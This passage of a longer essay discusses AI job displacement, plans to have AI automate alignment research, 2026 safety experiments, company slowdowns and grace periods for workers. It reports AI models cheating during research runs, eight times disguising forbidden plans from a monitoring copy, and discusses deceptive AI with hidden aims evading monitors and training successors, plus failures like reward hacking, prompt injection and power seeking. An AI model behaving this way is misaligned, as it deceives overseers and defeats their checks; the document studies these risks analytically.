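A government may also find it harder to help displaced workers the longer it waits, if those workers lose political influence along with their jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI provides these instead, people could slowly lose control without anyone seizing power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which a government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

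Strikes are the clearest example of influence that comes from work. In April 1919, striking telephone operators shut down most service in New England for six days and won a raise. The same strike would have disrupted a network of dial telephones much less.

Workers can lose this power before they lose their jobs. In the invented occupation, an employer could credibly threaten to replace workers with AI from 2030, three years before employment is down 10%. The threat would be weaker if installing the AI took a long time, since a strike could still stop work for months. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that machine-learning researchers can now influence AI companies by refusing to work for irresponsible ones, but will lose most of that influence once AI does their research.

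MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why some opportunities close early, and each has a counterpart in the politics of displacement:

1. *Precedents last.* The last major treaty on outer space has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The first rules for sharing income from AI could prove as durable.
2. *Institutions take years to build or change.* Even very capable AI might not speed up negotiations much, and politicians and company heads usually stay in office for years.
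3. *People agree to share more readily before they know who will win.* A country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits of advanced AI to a 20% chance of all of them. Once it has won the race, it has no such reason to share. The same could apply to AI companies asked to fund payments to displaced workers.

They do not recommend doing everything early. Some problems are better left until AI can help solve them, and training people now for jobs that AI may soon do would probably be wasteful.

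Pensioners show that people can hold political power without working, as long as elections decide who governs. Most do no paid work and could not threaten an effective strike, but older Americans vote at higher rates than young ones, and politicians are very reluctant to cut Social Security.

Displaced workers might not be in the same position as pensioners. Pensioners earned their benefits through past contributions, and most younger voters expect to become pensioners themselves. Pensioners are also a minority, so a larger number of workers can support them through taxes. If most adults had no work, the money would have to come from the owners of AI and other capital, who might be few and able to move their wealth abroad. Greek pensioners could vote, but their government still cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 because it depended on foreign lenders who demanded savings.

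The pensioners' example therefore counts against the strongest version of the argument, in which people who don't work have no influence. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which they find it harder to win new benefits than to defend old ones. Similarly, Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has since saved much of the revenue in a public fund. In both cases people had established their rights before they came to depend on them, which supports passing laws while most adults still work.

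### When only some people lose their work

Partial displacement could be harder to govern than total displacement. If AI did all the work, nearly everyone would need another source of income, and nobody would doubt the cause. If it displaced a tenth of workers, the rest would still earn wages and benefit from cheaper services, and some might blame the unemployed for not adapting. Employers would still need people for many jobs, so legislators would worry that generous benefits might discourage people from working.

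If the government paid for benefits by taxing wages, the cost would fall largely on people who still had jobs. Suppose everyone earned the same before AI, and the government replaced half the pay of those who lost their jobs. With 10% of workers displaced, the rest would give up about 5.6% of their pay to fund the benefits. With half displaced, they would give up 50%, which few would accept. A government would need to start taxing profits or AI long before that, while many voters still saw no reason for a new tax.

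Governments would also find it difficult to decide who qualified. An accountant might lose her job because of AI, a recession or a badly run employer, and the employer's stated reason might be false. Trade Adjustment Assistance had this problem because workers had to prove why they lost their jobs. Congress later loosened the test, but it let the programme lapse for newly displaced workers in 2022. A benefit for everyone who loses a job, with extra weeks when unemployment is high, would not require proof of the cause. It may also be easier to pass, because people who still have jobs could expect to use it themselves.

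## Developers' claims that AI will do the alignment research

AI companies, like governments, have little time to prepare, and they don't yet know how to control AI that is much more capable than people. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and several companies plan to have AI do much of this research.

The plan is a loop:

1. People build an AI that is about as good at research as they are, and check that it is safe to use.
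2. The company runs many copies of it and assigns a large share of them to alignment research.
3. The copies work out how to train and test a somewhat more capable AI safely.
4. The new AI takes over the research, and the loop repeats.

People would have to do most of the alignment work themselves only for the first AI. But a mistake in that AI could carry over into every later one, and the developer would have to keep copies of the AI working on safety when it could use them to build better products.

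### From Superalignment to the present plans

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the best-known version of the plan, announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It expected existing methods, which relied on people judging an AI's answers, to fail once AI was much smarter than its judges. The team therefore planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

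OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. That was a fixed amount, not a share of what the company acquired later. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of the initial amount is about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the amount it was promised.

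OpenAI still intends to automate alignment research, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this as one reason to build an automated AI researcher. But it is more guarded than the 2023 announcement. The company admits that it does not know how to get all the way to self-improving AI safely, and that it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capability. It gives a target date for building the researcher but none for solving alignment. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, at the same time, OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

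Leike moved to Anthropic, which has published the most detailed experiments on the idea. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already help build their successors could also help align them. In August the company wrote that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, it "might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors". Google DeepMind is more tentative. In its 2025 paper on AGI safety, it accepts that AI may have to take on more safety work if research accelerates, but it does not make an automated safety researcher its main target.

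### An experiment on ten alignment failures

Anthropic's first large test concerned how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, a problem central to the plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents propose and test solutions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23%.

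A broader experiment followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten widely studied kinds of bad behaviour that a released model could plausibly show. For each, they picked a small open model that had plenty of room to improve and scored between 5% and 90% on every test of that behaviour. They set the minimum because a score near zero might mean the model lacked the ability to do better.

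Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. A copy would read a shared survey of earlier research, propose a training method, write it up, and train the small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result and posted the score where all five could see it. Before each run, another copy of Claude read the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

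The score for each test was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improved from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one of them. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives a score of 30%, whereas the ordinary average would be 50%.

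| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
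| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

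All ten failures became less common, but more than half the gap remained for four of them. The improvements also appeared on a test Claude had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They mostly persisted in Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving.

An appendix to the paper shows that the methods made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The headline results leave this out, and Anthropic writes in its summary that the methods worked without degrading the models' capabilities. In the experiment, a method was rejected only if the drop was statistically clear, which required roughly 11 to 13 points.

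### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as Claude's. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures, after about six hours of searching on average.

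Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores. Claude could try about 150 methods for each failure and learn from every result. Picking the highest of 150 scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was.

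The size of Claude's lead also depends on whether it is compared with the average or the best human result. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20% on average. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. A fairer test would give people the same number of attempts, but that would be expensive, since Claude cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150.

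Anthropic instead suggests that people choose the tests and refine the promising methods that Claude finds. Claude may need little help with the search, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that started without one. But its methods were mostly conventional. For sycophancy, 98% of them used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can improve known methods when it has a score to aim at, but much weaker evidence that it can find new ones.

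The part of the study closest to the full plan had a weaker AI align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the best set had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures and did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

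### Research without a score to aim at

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what a good answer would be. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question, which is close to alignment research, was how the personalities that a language model adopts are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables is receiving unfamiliar data.

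For each question, the AI had six days, $3,000 to spend on running itself, additional credit for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who had written the original papers graded its work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both of the AI's papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 out of 6.

The AI did all the engineering. It repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Its first ideas resembled the human researchers', but it abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. On the personality question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It finished both projects with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

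The AI also had trouble using criticism. A copy of it never recommended accepting the drafts in fifteen rounds of review, but the AI mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. An alignment team with the same habits could discard a working method because one small experiment failed.

The study has weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the graders had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions and knew an AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are known for expecting slow progress. But the AI's papers broke basic submission rules, and a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

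The same model did well in one experiment and badly in the other, so the difference in results probably comes largely from the tasks. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude received a score soon after each half-hour of training that showed whether its idea had helped. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI had to judge for itself whether an experiment answered the question. Alignment research needs both abilities, because someone has to notice a new kind of failure and design a test for it before an AI can start improving the score.

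### How much research AI does inside the companies

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI measured this itself, partly by using an AI to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Agents that often need help with tasks of this length would probably need more help with tasks that take several days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

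Anthropic published a different measure later that month. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). "Leads" is level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

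None of the work had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings.

A large share of AI-led work does not make research proportionally faster. Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. If the index measured shares of working time, and the 26% that Claude leads took no time, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to double, the roughly 64% at level 3 would also have to go 1.6 times as fast. The Next Web reports that human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic, much as it did for the software developers Demirer and colleagues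 studied.

Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated research and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. Part of the case was a staff survey, which METR thought had too few respondents and insufficiently detailed questions. METR's experiment with software developers had already shown that such self-reports can be unreliable.

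METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic now plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could check the index against the original records.

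### Crunch time

The plan has to work within a limited time. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, uses "crunch time" to mean the period between AI automating AI research and AI becoming too powerful to control. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, she argued that it could be very short, perhaps a year or less, though she said it might be longer. If OpenAI met its March 2028 target and crunch time lasted a year, the company would have until March 2029. Cotra expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s.

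During crunch time, companies would have to move a great deal of AI labour from making AI smarter to alignment research. Cotra would also use that labour to defend against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and to help institutions adapt. She worries that companies will not make this shift. They describe it as their strategy, but none had committed to a stated share of AI labour, and a company that diverted half of its AI researchers to safety could fall behind a rival that diverted none.

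Anthropic has since reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, though it did not commit to a share. For research that AI was driving, the share was about 12%. The company cautions that safety research can take a lot of people's time without using much computing power, so these figures may understate its effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies regularly track such measures, including whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

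More AI labour may not help with experiments that take a long time. A year has room for about 17,500 consecutive half-hour training runs, but only 26 two-week runs. Running experiments in parallel helps only when none depends on another's result. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

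For this reason Cotra wants people to start on slow work before crunch time begins. She also wants companies to report their best internal test scores about every three months, rather than only when they release a model. She would also watch the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. As long as people have to approve everything, they limit the speed of research, so a sharp rise in that share would be a sign that crunch time was near.

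### Whether people could check the work

An AI that wrote a thousand alignment papers in a week would be little use if nobody could tell which were right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate such work. People can judge the output, for example by repeating an experiment, or judge the process by examining how the AI reached its answer and whether it was trying to give a good one.

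Experimental research is usually the easiest kind to judge by its output. Anyone with the right tests can check whether a training method makes a model less likely to help with disguised harmful requests. It is much harder to check an argument that a future AI will stay honest once it can escape human control, because testing this could be catastrophic. Chen and colleagues cite a similar concern, that an automated researcher is most dangerous where flawed human judgement lets its mistakes pass.

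Carlsmith proposes using AI first for experimental research, including research on how to check work. AI could test ways of helping human judges find mistakes, study how training carries over to new situations, and make models' reasoning easier to inspect. People could then use the improved methods to evaluate work that they cannot judge today. This seems the most promising route, but people would eventually have to trust those methods on questions where they cannot find the right answer independently.

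AI can already do some of the checking. CORE-Bench tests whether AI can rerun the code and data behind a published paper and get the same results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Rerunning the code would catch results that can't be reproduced, but not a sound experiment that answers the wrong question.

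Kirgis and colleagues' study gives some idea of how well AI judges research. The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts considered most serious, but listed them alongside minor complaints, and the AI doing the research gave both similar weight. Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

The volume of work is also a problem. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Its monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of their work each week for further review, and passes about 50 of the most urgent cases to people. People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged cases, and they rely on AI to choose which ones.

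### Whether an untrusted AI can help align its successor

Checking is even harder if the AI is trying to mislead people, which is why critics consider the plan circular. An AI with hidden aims could design a training method that passes every test and gives its successor the same aims. Asking that AI whether the method is safe would add no assurance, since it would say yes either way.

Cotra accepts that the plan to have AI do alignment research sounds crazy, but she thinks the basic principle is sound. She compares it to the police using cars and computers, which criminals also use. She is fairly optimistic that early AI systems could help people control the next generation, which would help with the one after. Her comparison is imperfect because AI systems, unlike police cars, may have aims of their own.

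A better reply is that a company can check the AI's work without trusting its claims. It can hide some of the tests, have a separate system monitor the work, and run the final evaluation where the AI cannot interfere. OpenAI's 2023 plan also included deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods would detect them. If the methods missed these models, OpenAI would know not to rely on those methods.

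Chen and colleagues used several of these precautions. Their monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, Claude resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from the 39 attempts.

However, the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on Claude writing down what it intended to do. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating but warns that this might not hold for future models. A more deceptive AI could leave its intentions out of its written reasoning, and a monitor that is a copy of the same model might share its aims. A company could use a different, weaker model as the monitor, but that model may not understand what it is reading.

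Small risks also add up as the loop repeats. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the right aims, and nobody could correct a failure afterwards, the chance that ten generations in a row would succeed is about 60%. The precautions should work best at the start, while people still design the tests and understand the results. If AI later designs the tests, people will find it harder to notice that an earlier generation went wrong.

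## What AI-run alignment research would do to the length of the period

An AI that could do alignment research might also be able to do the work of accountants and lawyers. The argument for this is short:

1. Alignment research is hard cognitive work.
2. An AI that did it reliably could do most other work that people do on a computer.
3. A developer's date for automating the research is therefore also a date for automating most office work.

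OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the argument holds and the company meets its target, AI would be able to do most office work by then.

The argument depends on difficulty being a single scale, but work that is hard for people is not always hard for machines. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could not have run a reception desk. Alignment research involves reading, programming, planning and writing, so success at it would be better evidence about office work than success at chess was. How much better depends on which parts of the research the AI can do. In Anthropic's August experiment, Claude mostly improved known methods and received a score soon after each attempt. A claims manager gets no such score for her decision to refuse a customer. An AI that could also choose the research questions and judge its own results would be much closer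 to doing her job.

An AI laboratory is an unusually easy workplace to automate. Its records are digital, a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, and the people who find a fault in the AI can retrain it. Few insurers or law firms have all these advantages. AI might therefore be able to do alignment research long before it can replace an experienced lawyer, though it might do a lot of routine office work even earlier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work as separate milestones.

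The argument that automating research would lead to automating other jobs is more convincing if the effect is indirect. An AI researcher that could not do a lawyer's job might still help build an AI that could. The time between automating research and automating legal work would then depend on how fast the research went and on whether developers could learn how lawyers do their work, since much of that knowledge has never been written down.

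Even if both dates were March 2028, displacement would only become feasible then. The insurer in the earlier example needed 42 months to start using AI, so it would start in September 2031, and only if the AI was cheaper than its staff by then.

### Why trustworthy AI would spread faster

Many alignment failures are also reasons not to buy an AI product. An employer can't let an AI manage its email if the AI obeys instructions hidden in the messages, and a law firm can't use one that reveals clients' secrets. Claude reduced both problems in small models in the August experiment. If AI-run research solved them in commercial products, employers would have one less reason to delay adopting AI, and the grace period would be shorter.

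An alignment failure can keep an AI product off the market. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An employer would worry about the same faults in an AI with access to its accounts. In November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as a tool for professional work.

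The time that better alignment saves depends on what else an employer is waiting for. Suppose a bank spends three years reorganising and then two more gathering proof that the AI won't misuse customers' accounts. If the bank could trust the AI from the start, it would save two years. A second bank that gathers the proof while it reorganises would save nothing. (The numbers are for illustration.)

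Employers also have to rely on how trustworthy an AI seems, which may be misleading. An AI with hidden aims that passed every test could spread through firms as quickly as a safe one.

### Computing power kept inside the laboratory

A developer that uses its best AI for its own research has less computing power left for customers. If a company can run a million copies of a new model and assigns 600,000 of them to research, customers have to share the other 400,000, so the price stays high and fewer employers can afford to replace people. But the copies doing research also improve the AI, so outside use starts later and then rises more sharply, because customers eventually get a much better model.

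Safety work can account for only a little of this delay so far, judging by the small share of Anthropic's research computing it used in July. That share would have to grow a great deal before alignment research noticeably reduced the computing available to customers.

Keeping AI inside the laboratory can lengthen the grace period without giving governments and other outsiders more time to respond. Suppose an AI can do a certain job in January 2028, and employment in that job falls by 10% four years after the AI's release. If the developer releases it at once, the grace period is four years. If the developer keeps it for a year, the grace period is five years, but outsiders learn about the AI a year later, so they still have only four years to respond. If the AI also improves enough during that year that firms adopt it in three years, the grace period is again four years, and outsiders have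 only three years to respond.

### What the slowdowns of 2026 delayed

Developers may also wait for safety results before they train or release a model. Postponing training delays the feasibility date, while withholding a finished model lengthens the grace period itself, because the AI exists but employers can't use it. Either delay helps a government that has already begun to prepare.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. An open letter asked for a six-month pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks that made little sense because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Researchers now have much more to study. He believes that "an extra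 year or two" before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He also thinks the public needs more time to deliberate, which is the part of his case most relevant to jobs.

In February, Anthropic loosened its commitment to stop developing more capable AI if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would now stop only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change made a future delay less likely.

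Even so, both companies slowed down in the second half of the year. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before its limited release. In September the company paused training again after a model in training got access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

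The most recent delays are at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and has postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, so it is evidently not leaving that work to Claude.

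| Slowdown | Length | What it delayed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | About two weeks | Training of its newest models |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models |
| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor came out on 17 November | Release of a new flagship model |
| Anthropic's release pause | Until its misuse classifiers improve | General release of new frontier models |
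| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks, from November to January | Training of its next generation |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned and then got a newer model.

All five slowdowns delayed new models but didn't withdraw any that employers were already using, so an employer could spend the whole autumn replacing staff with the AI it had. AI also became cheaper. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra slightly outperformed GPT-6 Astra on the Agents' Last Exam test at less than a third of the cost. Cheaper models could shorten the grace period in jobs that AI can already do but at too high a price, even while companies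 postpone smarter models.

### How much time a slowdown gains

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a legal "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. After training a significantly better model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

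Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these measures would delay AI. If companies applied the longer wait to every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on companies following the rule throughout very rapid progress.

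In the model, the six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can still find better methods to use in January. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", but he is comparing them with the lead of one American company over another, which is rarely more than a few months.

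For jobs, even the high estimate of five months is modest, about a tenth of the four years that the support programme in the earlier example would take to legislate and build. To gain Amodei's year or two, companies would need nine to seventeen consecutive six-week delays, each holding back progress by the full six weeks.

Competition makes longer slowdowns difficult. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and complains that it must make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A slowdown of one or two years in the United States alone could use up that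 lead. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lifland thinks making the risk very low would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research, and therefore probably requires an agreement with China.

Amodei considers an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the worry about China applies mainly to a one-sided pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody. He also finds that companies have not given their outside evaluators all the access they promised. The missing access matters for any agreement to slow down, because each company would want proof that the others were complying.

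### Faster research on everything else

An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable, since both involve designing training methods, running experiments and interpreting results. If a company uses it for both, later capabilities arrive sooner.

AI may already be speeding up AI development. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributes much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI. METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff, so its estimate is better evidence than the company's own survey. But AI gets the clearest feedback on well-specified tasks, and progress on other work may be slower. Constantin reports that Anthropic says it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first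 public model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity.

Suppose AI would need six more years to do all office work at today's pace. If research went twice as fast, it would need three. A delay of five months, the top of Lifland's range, would restore only about a seventh of the time lost. (The six years are for illustration.)

Faster research can also shorten the time between one occupation's feasibility date and the next. In another invented case, AI learns to do a claims analyst's job in 2028 and, at today's pace, would learn to negotiate settlements in 2036. An analyst who retrained as a negotiator could have eight years before AI could also do her new job. If research went twice as fast after 2028, she would have four years, and retraining might take one or two of them.

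Waiting periods restrict only the use of a new model to improve future models' capabilities, in an attempt to gain the alignment research without all of this acceleration. In practice, alignment research can be hard to tell apart from capabilities research. For example, training on human feedback began largely as a way to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into ChatGPT, one of the fastest-growing products in history.

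### Whether gradual release gives notice

OpenAI has long defended releasing AI in steps. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. He also thought it safer for AGI to arrive early and improve slowly, because developers might later have accumulated so much computing power that AI would improve very suddenly.

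Public releases give notice of what AI can do, because anyone can try a new model on their own work and legislators can question witnesses about a product instead of a prediction. But employers get the same notice and can usually act on it sooner. A firm that has connected one model to its records may be able to switch to a better one within days, so gradual release also shortens the diffusion lag. New models can also come out too quickly for a government to respond to each one. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. At that pace, about twenty new models would come out while a government spent four years building a programme.

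The public gets no warning from AI that a company uses only internally. Cotra told Wiblin that an AI good enough at AI research could speed up progress inside a company before outsiders expected it, while the company published test results only when it released a model. The public could then see a helpful assistant one year and an AI able to replace most office staff the next. If crunch time lasted only a year, all of it could pass between two releases.

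OpenAI's hidden lead currently appears small, judging by its own figures. The company has published its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text (lower is better). According to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.76 and an unreleased model scores 0.73. The best score fell by more than 0.16 during the first eleven months of 2026, so at that average rate the unreleased model is at most about two months ahead. The comparison is rough because equal falls in perplexity may not mean equal gains in ability.

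If OpenAI keeps publishing the scores of unreleased models, outsiders will know when the gap is widening, but not which jobs are at risk. OpenAI's chart has only a question mark for scores between 0.68 and 0.70, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says he does not know what abilities will appear there. Cotra regards faster progress inside the companies as a late but very clear warning, and METR's work at Anthropic is an early example of outsiders measuring that progress.

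### If the plan works, and if it fails

The effect on the grace period depends on whether AI-run alignment research succeeds and whether developers slow down. In an imaginary occupation, AI could do the work in 2032 and employment would be down 10% by 2037 if people kept doing most of the research at today's pace. The table shows how these dates might change.

| Alignment plan | Developers | AI can do the work | Employment down 10% | Grace period |
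|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Do not slow down | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years (shorter) |
| Succeeds | Delay training by two years | 2032 | 2035 | 3 years (shorter, but starts later) |
| Fails | Notice, and hold the AI back until 2036 | 2030 | 2041 | 11 years (longer) |
| Fails | Do not slow down | 2030 | 2033, later or never | Shorter, longer or meaningless |

If the plan succeeds and nobody slows down, job losses come sooner, both because research goes faster and because employers trust the result. This is the best of the fast outcomes for safety, and the hardest for a government that has not prepared. A two-year delay in training makes every date two years later but leaves the grace period at three years, because employers still adopt a trustworthy AI quickly. In this example, the delay would have to exceed two years for job losses to come after 2035, and four years for them to come later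 than they would have without AI-run research.

If the plan fails and developers notice, they may keep the AI inside the laboratory for years. Employers would get it late and might then adopt it cautiously. However, the table's eleven years apply only to work that needs the new AI, because older models would remain on sale. People whose jobs those models can do would get no extra time.

Whether AI-run alignment research would lengthen or shorten the grace period is least certain if the research fails and developers carry on. If the AI's faults stay hidden, firms would adopt it as fast as they would a safe one. If it causes public disasters that people contain, regulators and insurers could keep it out of offices for a long time. If people lose control of it, the timing of economic displacement may no longer matter.

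### Grace's argument that the two risks are one

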